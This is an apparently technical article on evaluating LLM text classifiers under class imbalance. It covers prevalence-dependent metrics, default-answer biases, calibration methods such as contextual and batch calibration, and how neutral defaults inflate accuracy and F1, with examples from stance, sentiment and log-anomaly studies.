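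Medical researchers have long made this argument, because a doctor sees the test result and not the disease. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, measures like recall suit the general assessment of a test, while doctors and patients interpreting a result typically need precision. Godau and colleagues also concede that scores that depend on prevalence can reflect the clinical interest much better than scores that don't.

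Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, based a contest on this view, for systems that look for early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus. The hidden test set had about seven normal images for every abnormal one, so the organisers repeatedly resampled it to 100 to 1, a ratio they considered realistic. One of their main scores was precision at the point where a system finds 90% of the abnormal images. Several systems separated the two kinds of image well overall, but most had low precision.

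They also argue that averaging the recalls of the classes can overstate how useful a system is. For example, a system that finds 90% of abnormal images and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones has an average recall of 0.925. If normal images outnumber abnormal ones 100 to 1, about 85% of its alarms would be false. A clinic could reasonably reject the system because of this share of false alarms, which the average recall does not measure.

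I find this a good argument for reporting precision, but a weaker one for F1.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but the campaign group may care far more about one than the other. The argument also requires the mix of classes in the test set to match the real one, and in many test sets it doesn't. For example, precision measured on the merged set of scientific claims described earlier doesn't reflect precision in any real application.

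Sometimes there is no single right mix. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) consider LLM judges that decide, for example, which answers from other models violate a policy. Evaluators use these judges to compare violation rates across models, so the class mix can differ from model to model. The paper shows that choosing a judge by precision or F1 can favour one that distorts these rates. Opitz advises first asking how the class shares in the test data compare with those expected in the application, and relying less on prevalence-dependent scores when the answer is uncertain.

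### When recall changes too

All of these calculations assume that recall and the error pattern stay fixed when the mix changes. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that this assumption is often unreasonable. They said it fails when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the features a classifier uses are causes of the class.

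Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the assumption holds in many cases where the class causes the features. If an infection spreads, more patients have it, but infected patients still have the same kinds of symptoms, so a test based on symptoms should keep the same recall.

Webb and Ting agreed that the reverse case is different. They gave the example of a golfer who plays only when free and when the weather is pleasant. Suppose the weather is pleasant on half of all days, and a classifier predicts "play" on exactly those days. If the golfer is free 80% of the time, the classifier is wrong on 17% of the days in the "don't play" class. If the golfer gets busier and is free only 20% of the time, golf becomes rarer and the error rate within that class rises to 44%.

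Opinions shape what people write, much as infections cause symptoms. But Fawcett and Flach accept that subclasses can cause trouble even when the class causes the features, and a catch-all class like neutral has many subclasses. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of announcements and 45% of ambiguous posts as neutral. If the neutral class is split evenly between the two, its recall is 0.70. If announcements rise to 80% of the class, its recall rises to 0.85, and the share of neutral posts mislabelled as support falls from 15% to 7.5%. Precision for support then rises from 0.341 to 0.483, even though the shares of the three main classes are still 80%, 10% and 10%.

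Both kinds of change probably affected the hate speech results. The models' average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. A lower share of hateful tweets would reduce this score even if the models performed just as well on each class. But the type of hate also differed. Political hate was more common in the random tweets than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries, and models did better where the targets of hate matched those that researchers had studied (a correlation of 0.76). Tonneau and colleagues don't separate the two effects, so the drop doesn't show how large either one was.

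Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that a medical test developed where a disease is common typically finds a smaller share of cases where the disease is rare, but also raises fewer false alarms per healthy person. The first change lowers precision and the second raises it, so precision projected from fixed rates could be too high or too low. It is unclear whether stance and sentiment classifiers follow the same pattern.

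A researcher can partly check the assumption without new labels. If 4% of the new posts are support, the old confusion matrix implies that the classifier should label 17.2% of all the new posts as support. If it labels 25% instead, either the 4% estimate is wrong or the classifier's error rates have changed. People would have to label some of the new posts to find out which.

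## Why language models favour one answer

The car-ban classifier spreads its errors evenly over the two wrong labels, but many language models give one label much more often than the texts justify. A model's *default answer* is a label it tends to give regardless of the text. The default may be the dominant label, as when a model calls nearly everything neutral and most posts are neutral, but it can also be a rare one. A default can have different causes, and more than one can affect the same test.

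### Words that start ahead

An LLM generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. When it classifies a post about the car ban, its answer depends on the probabilities of "neutral", "support" and "oppose". The post affects these probabilities, but so do the rest of the prompt and the model's training, so one label can be more probable than the others before the model has processed any post.

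Much of the analysis of this problem goes back to Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), who studied OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. To measure a model's bias towards a label, they replaced the text to be classified with "N/A". When the prompt contained a positive and a negative film review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. In another task, with 14 equally common topics, the model chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". They attributed this to how often the words occur in the training data. Across the 14 topics, how often GPT-3 predicted a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the label's name appeared on the web.

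Later work confirms the head start but casts doubt on that explanation. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, generate text from left to right like most LLMs. The other three are diffusion language models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over several rounds. For ten of the pairs, the researchers kept the same film reviews and changed only the words that stood for good and bad. With the labels "kind" and "cruel", Qwen3.5 labelled almost all of the 200 reviews "kind", although only half were positive. With "large" and "small", it labelled 48% of them "large".

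In 45 combinations of model and word pair, the model defaulted to one answer almost regardless of the text. In 33 of them, this default was the word the model had favoured before it saw any examples. But where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in ordinary text, the more common word became the default in only 7 of 14 cases, as chance would predict. Fourteen cases are few, but they suggest that word frequency alone does not predict the default. In a follow-up with four labels, the word favoured at the start became the default in only 33% of cases, against 25% by chance.

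### The examples in the prompt

Many prompts include a few texts with their correct labels. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured the most frequent label among these examples and the label of the last ones. The second effect could be stronger. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one last, the smallest GPT-3 model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. Reordering one set of four examples changed its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

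The mix of examples also affects much larger commercial models. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on medical images, asking whether a skin lesion was malignant or whether a chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax (air around the lung). When the researchers raised the share of positive examples and kept the total number constant, the share of positive answers also rose, mostly in a nearly straight line. The test images stayed the same, so the examples must be the cause. The test sets were small (104 and 100 images), and the researchers left out Claude's X-ray results because it declined to answer so often.

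The models also picked up different mixes of labels for different groups of patients. When malignant lesions were more common in the dark-skin examples than in the light-skin ones, or the reverse, the models' answers for the two groups diverged by as much as 30 percentage points. A stance prompt could have the same problem. If every example of opposition to the car ban comes from a shopkeeper, the model might lean towards "oppose" whenever the writer is a shopkeeper.

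Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the mix of examples to the one they expect in the data. For the car-ban posts, that would mean eight neutral examples out of ten. This is sensible if the aim is to predict each label at a realistic rate, but a stronger bias towards neutral may also make the model miss more supporters.

The effect of order is harder to predict than the GPT-3 results suggest. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite tendency in two Qwen2.5 models, whose predictions moved away from the labels they had just seen. Guo and Yuan gave one diffusion model the same examples in two orders, with "cat" and "dog" as the labels. When the labels alternated, the model answered "cat" for 82% to 100% of the texts. When all the "cat" examples came first, it answered "cat" for at most 17%. Both prompts had the same number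 of examples for each label, so balancing the examples doesn't guarantee balanced answers.

### Label length

An evaluator that compares the probabilities of complete labels tends to penalise longer ones, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and each extra token can only lower it. Suppose a fact-checking model gives "supported" a probability of 0.35 and "refuted" 0.25, each as a single token. It gives "not" 0.40, then "enough" and "information" 0.90 each. The probability of "not enough information" is 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.324, so the evaluator picks "supported", although "not" was the most likely first token. A model that writes out its most likely token at each step would have started with "not", so this penalty mainly affects tests that score labels by their probabilities.

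In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found this pattern when Llama 3.1 sorted questions by topic. The model greatly overused short labels such as "Health" and "Sports". The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this can favour long labels too much. In the fact-checking example, "not enough information" would score 0.687, far ahead of the other two. Even if "not" had a probability of only 0.10, the label would score 0.433, higher than a "supported" with 0.40. The later words are easy to predict after the first, so their high probabilities raise the mean. With this remedy, Llama 3.1 overused "Business & Finance" instead.

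### Fallback labels

Many label sets include an option for texts that fit nowhere else, such as "neutral" or "other", and prompts often tell the model to use it when in doubt. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, studied what happens then. They collected more than 58,000 comments, mostly in Bengali, from six social media platforms, and had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label them for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the comments as a check. These are the sentiment counts for those 500:

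| | Neutral | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 316 | 90 | 94 |
| ChatGPT | 446 | 23 | 31 |
| Gemini | 460 | 29 | 11 |
| Grok | 470 | 19 | 11 |
| Claude | 173 | 231 | 96 |

Three of the models labelled about nine in ten comments "neutral", while the human annotators did so for about six in ten. The same three overused "other" as a topic, assigning it to 390 to 441 comments, compared with 291 for the humans. On the yes-or-no questions, the models favoured "no". On average, they missed 79.9% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones.

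Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions. Annotators were told to fall back on "other", "neutral" and "no" in unclear cases, and the models' prompt added an instruction to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. All four models got the same instructions, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the instructions from the models' own tendencies. The human annotators followed the same fallback rule without overusing "neutral" to this extent. A vague definition of neutral could also have contributed.

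Claude used "neutral" about half as often as the humans and "negative" more than twice as often, which contradicts the paper's description of the collapse as universal across the models. The average count for "neutral" across the four models is 1.23 times the human count, which hides the difference between Claude's ratio of 0.55 and the other models' ratios of 1.41, 1.46 and 1.49.

A shared default also makes models agree. On sarcasm, the models agreed on about 96% of the "no" labels, yet their Fleiss' kappa was −0.001. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, with 0 meaning chance. When LLMs all favour the same label, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that their labels are right.

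A model may even answer "neutral" when the prompt doesn't offer it. One of the diffusion models that Guo and Yuan tested, a version trained for chat, sometimes gave an answer that was neither of the two labels offered. With three to eight examples in the prompt, more than nine in ten of these stray answers were "neutral". With 24 examples, the stray answers disappeared. The version without chat training never gave any, so chat training may be a cause, at least in this model.

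### Replies the code can't read

A default can also come from the evaluator's script that turns the LLM's text replies into labels. Suppose the script looks for "support" and "oppose" and records everything else as neutral. If 100 of the 1,000 replies about the car ban are refusals or rambling answers, spread evenly over the posts, about 80 of them belong to neutral posts and count as correct. The confusion matrix then shows a preference for "neutral" that the model doesn't have.

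A script can also misread valid answers. One of the models in Guo and Yuan's tests answered "ancient" for all 200 texts, but a script that read only the first token, "an", recorded no valid answers. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had a similar problem in *TriCalRAG*. Some replies from one model had extra text before the structured answer, and an early version of their script counted these valid replies as failures. After they fixed it, only 0.2% of replies were unreadable.

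Xu and colleagues sent failed queries again, which avoids inventing a label. Dropping failures is riskier, because a model may refuse one class of texts more often than the others, which would change the mix of classes. Li and colleagues avoid both problems by counting each failure as a miss.

### Calibration

A researcher who can see the label probabilities can try to remove the model's bias towards one label, so that a text with no content favours no label. In this literature the correction is called calibration, which has a different meaning from the calibrated probabilities discussed earlier.

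The method that Zhao and colleagues proposed, *contextual calibration*, has three steps:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, put an empty input such as "N/A" in place of the text, and record the probability of each label.
2. For each real text, divide the probability of each label by the probability it had for the empty input.
3. Choose the label with the highest result.

Here is an example with invented numbers for a post about the car ban:

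| | Neutral | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the post | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| First row divided by second | 0.83 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

Without calibration, the model labels the post "neutral". Compared with the input "N/A", the post makes "neutral" less likely and "oppose" twice as likely, so calibration changes the label to "oppose". Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities over three empty inputs and report that the method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

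Contextual calibration assumes that an empty input belongs equally to every class. This is reasonable for positive and negative reviews, but doubtful for a three-way task. A post that reads "N/A" expresses no stance, so its correct label is "neutral", and the correct label for a claim with no evidence is "not enough information". Contextual calibration would penalise the model for these correct answers. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem with pairs of texts. When a model had to judge whether an answer follows from a question and both were "N/A", it tended to predict "yes", apparently because the two matched. Fact-checking also compares two texts, so it could have the same problem.

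Zhou and colleagues proposed *batch calibration*, which needs no empty input. It averages the model's probability for each label over a batch of real texts, then divides each text's probabilities by those averages. Suppose the averages over the 1,000 posts are 0.70 for neutral, 0.16 for support and 0.14 for oppose. The post in the table then scores 0.71, 1.25 and 2.14, so the label is again "oppose". In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models, batch calibration did better than the older methods on average across 13 tasks.

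However, dividing by the batch average also removes real differences in prevalence. Suppose an unbiased model's average probabilities on the car-ban posts are 0.80 for neutral, 0.10 for support and 0.10 for oppose, matching the true shares. If it gives one post probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the calibrated scores are 0.875, 2.0 and 1.0, so the label changes from "neutral" to "support". If the original probabilities are right, the new label would be wrong for four out of five such posts. Batch calibration in effect treats the classes as equally common, so it is risky when one label dominates. A researcher who knows the prevalences can undo this by multiplying each score by the prevalence of its label.

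Guo and Yuan compared the two methods on the 45 collapsed combinations described above. Contextual calibration restored reasonably balanced answers in 16 of them, and batch calibration in all 45. The gap was wider with four labels, where contextual calibration restored balance in 49 of 894 collapsed settings and batch calibration in 824. But the two classes were equally common in the two-label tests, so any imbalance in the answers was bias, and the weakness of batch calibration could not be seen. Accuracy recovered in only 36 of the 45 combinations. In the other nine, the model used both labels about equally often but still couldn't tell the texts apart.

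Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combined calibration with the correction for length. They took the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities and divided it by the same mean for empty inputs. With Llama 3.1 and eight data sets, this raised the average macro F1 from 54.2 to 63.5 out of 100, while contextual calibration without the length correction reduced it to 15.4. Most of the gain came from data sets with many long labels. On the two data sets with only four or five classes, the new method did worse than no correction (78.0 against 83.8, and 38.2 against 42.3). It is therefore not clear that it would help in a three-way task with short labels.

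All these methods apply the same correction to every text. This works poorly when the prompt contains different examples for each text, because the default can then change from text to text. Tan and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the shift, using how improbable each example's label was under the model. On eight data sets, this raised the average performance of their two Qwen2.5 models by 4.59 and 3.54 percentage points over no calibration, but it requires labelled training data. Researchers can't use any of these corrections if their LLM returns only a label.

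### A test on computer logs

Patel and colleagues measured defaults in a two-class task, in which a model reads five lines from a computer system's log and decides whether they show an anomaly. They took 150 excerpts from each of four data sets, BGL, HDFS, Thunderbird and OpenStack, and half of the excerpts in each were anomalous. The main models were Mistral-Small, with 22 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 14 billion. Each got three kinds of prompt: one without examples, one with two fixed examples, and one with the three most similar excerpts from a labelled collection. The researchers called a setting degenerate if the model labelled more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the excerpts anomalous.

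Without examples, Mistral-Small called 99.3% of the excerpts anomalous on BGL, 98.7% on HDFS and 100% on OpenStack. Its accuracy was between 0.500 and 0.507, about the same as random guessing, but the paper gives F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72. A classifier that calls everything anomalous gets 0.67 when half of the items are anomalous. The 0.72 can't be right for these prediction rates, because even if Mistral-Small had found every anomaly, its F1 could not have exceeded 2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.987), or about 0.67.

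The two fixed examples didn't solve the problem. On HDFS and OpenStack they pushed both models the other way, and in one setting the share of excerpts called anomalous fell to 1.6%. With retrieved examples, seven of the eight combinations of model and data set were within the limits, compared with two without examples. F1 also rose, to between 0.92 and 0.94 on BGL. Part of this gain may come from copying, since logs are repetitive and a retrieved excerpt may be nearly identical to the one being classified. The researchers excluded the excerpt itself from the search but don't claim to have ruled out near-duplicates.

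They then tested whether calibration could do the same job. For this they read the model's probabilities directly instead of its written answers, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above. These are the degenerate settings out of eight for each kind of prompt:

| Prompt | No calibration | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 | 5 | 6 |
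| Retrieved examples | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total (of 24) | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Neither method helped reliably, and contextual calibration made two healthy settings degenerate. The batch calibration result seems surprising because Guo and Yuan report 45 out of 45, and both studies used balanced classes. This may be because subtracting an average balances the answers only if the scores are spread fairly evenly around it. If 90 texts score 0 and ten score 10, the average is 1 and only ten texts are above it.

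Patel and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, once on the same excerpts:

| Data set | Called anomalous, no examples | F1 | Called anomalous, retrieved examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 92.0% | 0.704 | 56.7% | 0.938 |
| Thunderbird | 86.0% | 0.735 | 58.7% | 0.920 |
| HDFS | 11.3% | 0.261 | 24.0% | 0.342 |
| OpenStack | 18.0% | 0.216 | 17.3% | 0.337 |

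Without examples, Haiku defaulted to "anomaly" on two data sets and "normal" on the other two. Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters leaned the same way on all four, so Patel and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the data. The model must matter too, because Mistral-Small called nearly everything anomalous on HDFS and OpenStack, where Haiku and Llama defaulted to "normal". The default seems to depend on the combination of model, prompt and data, so a test on one data set is weak evidence of the default on another.

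### Comparing prediction rate with prevalence

The simplest way to check whether a model defaults to one label is to compare each label's prediction rate with its prevalence. Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the prediction rate alongside F1 as standard practice. But their fixed limits of 15% and 85% only make sense for balanced data, because if 95% of posts are neutral, a perfect classifier predicts "neutral" 95% of the time.

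A label's prediction rate can differ from its prevalence even when the classifier has no default. The car-ban classifier underuses "neutral" and gives "support" about twice as often as it should, yet it has no preference for any label. There are more neutral posts to get wrong, so the number it misses exceeds the number of other posts it labels "neutral". In a three-way task, if a classifier has the same recall of at least one third on every class and its errors are evenly spread, its prediction rate for each label falls between that label's prevalence and one third. A rate outside that range suggests a preference.

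By this test, three of the models that labelled the Bengali comments clearly favoured "neutral". ChatGPT, for example, used it for 89% of the comments, although only 63% were neutral. Claude's rate for "neutral", 35%, is just inside the range, but it labelled 46% of the comments "negative" when only 18% were, so its default was apparently "negative". The test is rough because real classes differ in difficulty, and some pairs of labels may be easier to confuse than others.

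Assigning a label less often than the humans did also limits recall. Gemini labelled only 11 comments positive, while the humans labelled 94, so its recall for that label can't be higher than 12%.

A close match, however, doesn't show that the model can tell the classes apart. The same-rate guesser matches a model's prediction rates exactly and has no skill. Claude labelled 96 of the Bengali comments positive, almost exactly the human count, but they could be entirely different comments. Pooling data sets can also produce a match by accident. Over all four sets of logs, Haiku without examples called 51.8% of the excerpts anomalous, close to the true 50%, because its opposite defaults on different sets cancelled out.

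Llama-3.1's results with retrieved examples show that how closely a model matches the true share of anomalies can be a poor measure of its skill. On HDFS it called 53.3% of the excerpts anomalous, very close to the true share, but its F1 was 0.568. It found 44 of the 75 anomalies, while random guessing at the same rate would find 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. On BGL its rate of 60% was further from the true share, but its F1 of 0.909 means it found all 75 anomalies.

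## What a favoured answer does to each class's scores

A default answer moves the three classes' scores in different directions, which we can work out with a simple model. Suppose the car-ban classifier labels the posts as before, but then replaces its label with the default answer on a randomly chosen share d of them. It keeps all its own labels when d is 0 and becomes the constant classifier when d is 1.

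### Precision and recall with a neutral default

Take neutral as the default and look at support first. A share d of the posts that the classifier would have labelled support now get the label neutral. The choice is random, so support loses the same share of its correct labels and its wrong ones:

- correct: (1 − d) × the old count
- predicted: (1 − d) × the old count
- actual: unchanged

Precision stays the same because the factor cancels, while recall falls to (1 − d) times its old value. The same is true of the oppose class.

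The neutral class gains recall, because the default answer is right for every neutral post that gets it. If its recall was r, it is now r + d(1 − r). Its precision becomes

precision = [(1 − d) × q × old precision + d × p] / [(1 − d) × q + d]

where q is the old prediction rate for neutral and p is its prevalence. This is a weighted average of the old precision and p, the precision of random guessing. As d grows, the precision moves towards p, which is 0.80 here.

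At d = 0.5, for example, 400 of the 800 neutral posts get the default answer, which is right. The classifier judges the other 400 itself and gets 280 right, so the total is 680. It now finds only 35 of the 100 supporters. These are the scores (oppose has the same values as support):

| | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral precision | 0.949 | 0.855 | 0.800 |
| Neutral recall | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |
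| Neutral F1 | 0.806 | 0.853 | 0.889 |
| Support precision | 0.341 | 0.341 | undefined |
| Support recall | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Support F1 | 0.459 | 0.346 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

At d = 0.5 the classifier ignores the text of half the posts, yet its accuracy and neutral F1 are higher than before. The gap between the neutral and support F1 scores grows from 0.35 to 0.51, and someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the classifier had become better at recognising neutral posts. F1 also understates the damage to the support class. Recall for that class halves, but its F1 falls by only a quarter because the classifier also assigns the label less often, which shrinks the denominator of F1.

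### The same habit with a rare default

Now let the default be support, again with d = 0.5. The classifier finds 85 of the 100 supporters, 280 of the 800 neutral posts and 35 of the 100 opponents:

| | Neutral default | Support default |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral F1 | 0.853 | 0.511 |
| Support F1 | 0.346 | 0.242 |
| Oppose F1 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Mean recall over the classes | 0.517 | 0.517 |

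The classifier gives its default answer equally often in both columns, and its mean recall is the same. Accuracy differs by 0.35 only because the default matches the dominant label in just one column.

Support's F1 also falls, from 0.459 to 0.242, even though support is now the favoured answer. As d rises from 0 to 1, the default class's F1 moves steadily from the classifier's score to the constant classifier's, 2p / (1 + p). With neutral as the default, it rises from 0.806 to 0.889, and with support as the default, it falls from 0.459 to 0.182. A random default therefore raises its class's F1 only if the classifier's original score was below the constant classifier's. Similarly, accuracy moves from the classifier's original accuracy towards the prevalence of the default label, so it rises only if that prevalence is higher.

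An automatic search for better prompts can raise its score by favouring the dominant label. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran a search that proposes changes to the prompt and keeps those that raise the score, using Qwen3-14B on questions from a benchmark about ageing. It produced two set-ups that raised accuracy from 0.203 to 0.540 and 0.545, but giving the same answer to every question would score 0.539 at best. On the mortality questions, where "Yes" was the dominant label, the model answered "Yes" 16.2% of the time before the search, and in 94.6% and 98.2% of its readable answers with the two new set-ups.

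Xu and Chen later varied the class mix used to score prompts during the search, with two smaller models and two other data sets. In all four comparisons, prompts chosen using an 80:20 mix found a smaller share of the rarer class than prompts chosen using a 50:50 mix. Xu and Chen warn that this does not show that a skewed mix caused the earlier collapse.

### A model that reviews its own labels

The same reward appears in a three-way stance task. For *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) collected German tweets about government measures against Covid-19 and had them labelled by trained students. Of the 3,046 tweets in their tests, 80.5% were neutral, 10.3% positive and 9.2% negative, very close to the mix in the car-ban example. They used four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters: GPT-OSS, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3.

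One of their methods has two steps. The model first labels a tweet without any examples. It then gets the tweet again with the label it chose, and a prompt to check whether the label fits the attitude in the text and replace it if it doesn't. The prompt includes an instruction to use the neutral label if the tweet expresses no clear opinion.

On the German tweets, the review raised the neutral F1 by an average of 15.9 percentage points and lowered the other two. Beck and colleagues also tried it on three English data sets, two of which have the same three classes. These are the average changes in F1, in percentage points, over the four models and three runs of each:

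| Tweets about | Neutral share | Neutral | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Covid-19 measures | 80.5% | +15.85 | −4.35 | −1.65 |
| US Covid-19 debates | 34.2% | −9.06 | +2.30 | −14.97 |
| US politics and social issues | 26.8% | −10.96 | −10.99 | −21.25 |

On the fourth set, which has tweets about company mergers and four possible labels, the most common label lost 8.4 points and the other three gained between 0.9 and 5.7.

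Beck and colleagues conclude that the review mostly relabels opinions as neutral, and that it helped on the German tweets only because most of them were neutral. The default-share model supports this. With 80.5% neutral tweets, the constant classifier's neutral F1 is 0.892, so a stronger neutral default can raise the score substantially. On the two English sets in the table, the constant classifier's neutral F1 is 0.51 and 0.42, so the same default would lower the neutral score of any reasonably good classifier.

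The results behind these averages vary widely. The neutral gain on the German tweets has a spread of 11.5 points. The losses for positive and negative have spreads of 6.2 and 15.2, which are larger than the losses, so the evidence that the review hurt those two classes is weak. Macro F1 rose for three of the models and fell for Ministral, from 40.0 to 34.7 out of 100. On the tweets about US politics and social issues, much of the average loss in macro F1 comes from Gemma, which fell from 72.5 to 25.8. Without Gemma, the average loss would be 3.6 points instead of 14.4.

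Beck and colleagues also found that the review changed 25.5% of the labels on the German tweets from wrong to right and 8.0% from right to wrong. This three-to-one ratio is not enough to show good judgement, because switching labels to "neutral" at random can also correct more than it spoils when most of the mistakes are on neutral posts. If the car-ban classifier answers "neutral" on a random half of the posts, for example, it corrects 120 of its 240 mistakes on neutral posts and spoils 70 of its 140 correct answers on the others.

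On the same tweets, Ministral appears to have labelled every tweet neutral when the prompt told it to think step by step. Its macro F1 was 29.73 in all three runs, which is exactly the score for labelling every tweet neutral (the average of 89.2 for neutral and 0 for each of the other two classes).

When Beck and colleagues added a short background text about each of these tweets, written by another language model, macro F1 fell by about 4 points, with a similar drop for all four models. Of the correct labels that turned wrong, 92% became positive or negative. They take this as a sign that the background text pushes models away from neutral and towards labelling tweets as positive or negative. Part of that 92% is unavoidable, however, because a correct neutral label can only turn wrong by becoming positive or negative.

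### Leaving the neutral class out of the score

Some evaluators leave the neutral F1 out of the headline score so that defaulting to neutral doesn't raise that score. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, did this for a stance detection contest, where the official score was the mean of the F1 scores for "favour" and "against". They treated the third class, "neither", like the irrelevant documents in a search, reasoning that few randomly chosen tweets reveal a stance on any given target.

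Mohammad and colleagues point out that their score still takes the third class into account, because a neutral tweet labelled "favour" lowers the precision for favour. An opinionated tweet labelled "neither" also lowers recall. Every possible error in a three-way task affects at least one of the two F1 scores, and only the number of correct neutral answers has no effect on them. With neutral as the default, the car-ban classifier's two-class F1 falls from 0.459 at d = 0 to 0.346 at d = 0.5 and 0 at d = 1, even though its accuracy rises.

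But a low two-class F1 doesn't reveal whether a model uses neutral too much or too little. Compare the car-ban classifier at d = 0.5 with one that finds 70 of the 100 supporters but labels 305 posts as support, and does the same with oppose:

| | Neutral default, d = 0.5 | Overuses support and oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled neutral | 795 | 390 |
| Support F1 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| Oppose F1 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
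| Two-class F1 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| Neutral F1 | 0.853 | 0.605 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first classifier misses 65% of the supporters and the second misses 30%, but most of the second one's support labels are wrong. Someone estimating how many people support the ban would get about 103 from the first and 305 from the second, and the two-class F1 would not reveal the difference.

The measure also does not protect against a default that is one of the two scored classes. In the main task of the 2016 contest, 57.3% of the test tweets were against their target and 18.4% were "neither". Mohammad and colleagues tested a baseline that ignored the tweet and gave the more common stance for its target, which was "against" for four targets and "favour" for climate change. It scored 65.22 out of 100, higher than 14 of the 19 teams.

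The score was this high partly because the organisers pooled the five targets, which gave the baseline correct answers in both classes. On the tweets about atheism alone, the baseline scored 0.842 for against and 0 for favour, an average of 0.421. A related contest in tweet sentiment also ranked systems by a two-class F1 until 2017, when *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017) made it a secondary measure and switched to mean recall, partly because F1 is sensitive to the mix of classes.

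All of this assumes that neutral posts and neutral answers stay in the counts. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) studied whether dialect and text complexity affect the stance a model assigns. Their posts were all for or against something, and the prompt allowed only those two answers. On PStance, a set of tweets about US politicians, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a weighted F1 of 0.711, which covers only those two stances. A separate appendix table shows that 61.3% of Llama's replies on PStance were "neutral", meaning any reply other than the two allowed.

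Llama's score of 0.711 almost certainly leaves those replies out and describes only the posts on which it took a side. If the replies counted as misses, Llama could have found at most 38.7% of the posts' stances, and even with perfect precision its F1 could not exceed 2 × 0.387 / 1.387 = 0.56. If it was right on about 71% of the posts where it took a side, counting the rest as misses would give an F1 of about 0.40. That would put it below Flan-T5, an older model that scored 0.693 and almost always gave one of the two allowed answers.

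Dubreuil and colleagues say that Llama's many neutral replies raise doubts about its reliability. But they name Mistral as one of the two best models, even though 66.0% of its replies on KE-MLM, another of their datasets, were neutral, compared with 63.8% of Llama's.

Dropping the neutral posts themselves can hide the opposite problem, when a model answers "neutral" too rarely. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested models on 1,274 Turkish product reviews, of which 22.6% were neutral. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters labelled only 6.0% of the reviews neutral and labelled 70.1% of the neutral ones positive. When they removed the neutral reviews from the test, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.708 to 0.868. The accuracy of BERTurk, a smaller model trained on labelled reviews, rose only from 0.837 to 0.904. The contest measure of Mohammad and colleagues would have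 penalised Llama's errors on neutral reviews, because neutral reviews labelled "positive" lower the precision for positive.

### Defaults that fall on hard texts

The default-share model predicts a high score for neutral and low scores for the other classes when neutral is the default, but other causes can produce the same pattern. In *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), which introduced the Chinese conversations that Li and colleagues later used, GPT-3.5 scored 53.8% on neutral and 28.0% on favour. The paper suggests that biases from pretraining or safety training steer the model towards neutral answers. On the same test set, Li and colleagues report the reverse pattern for GPT-5.6, with an F1 of 0.587 for neutral and 0.827 for favour. The mix of classes was the same, so it can't explain the difference. GPT-3.5 may have had a neutral default, or it may have been bad at following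 who was agreeing with whom.

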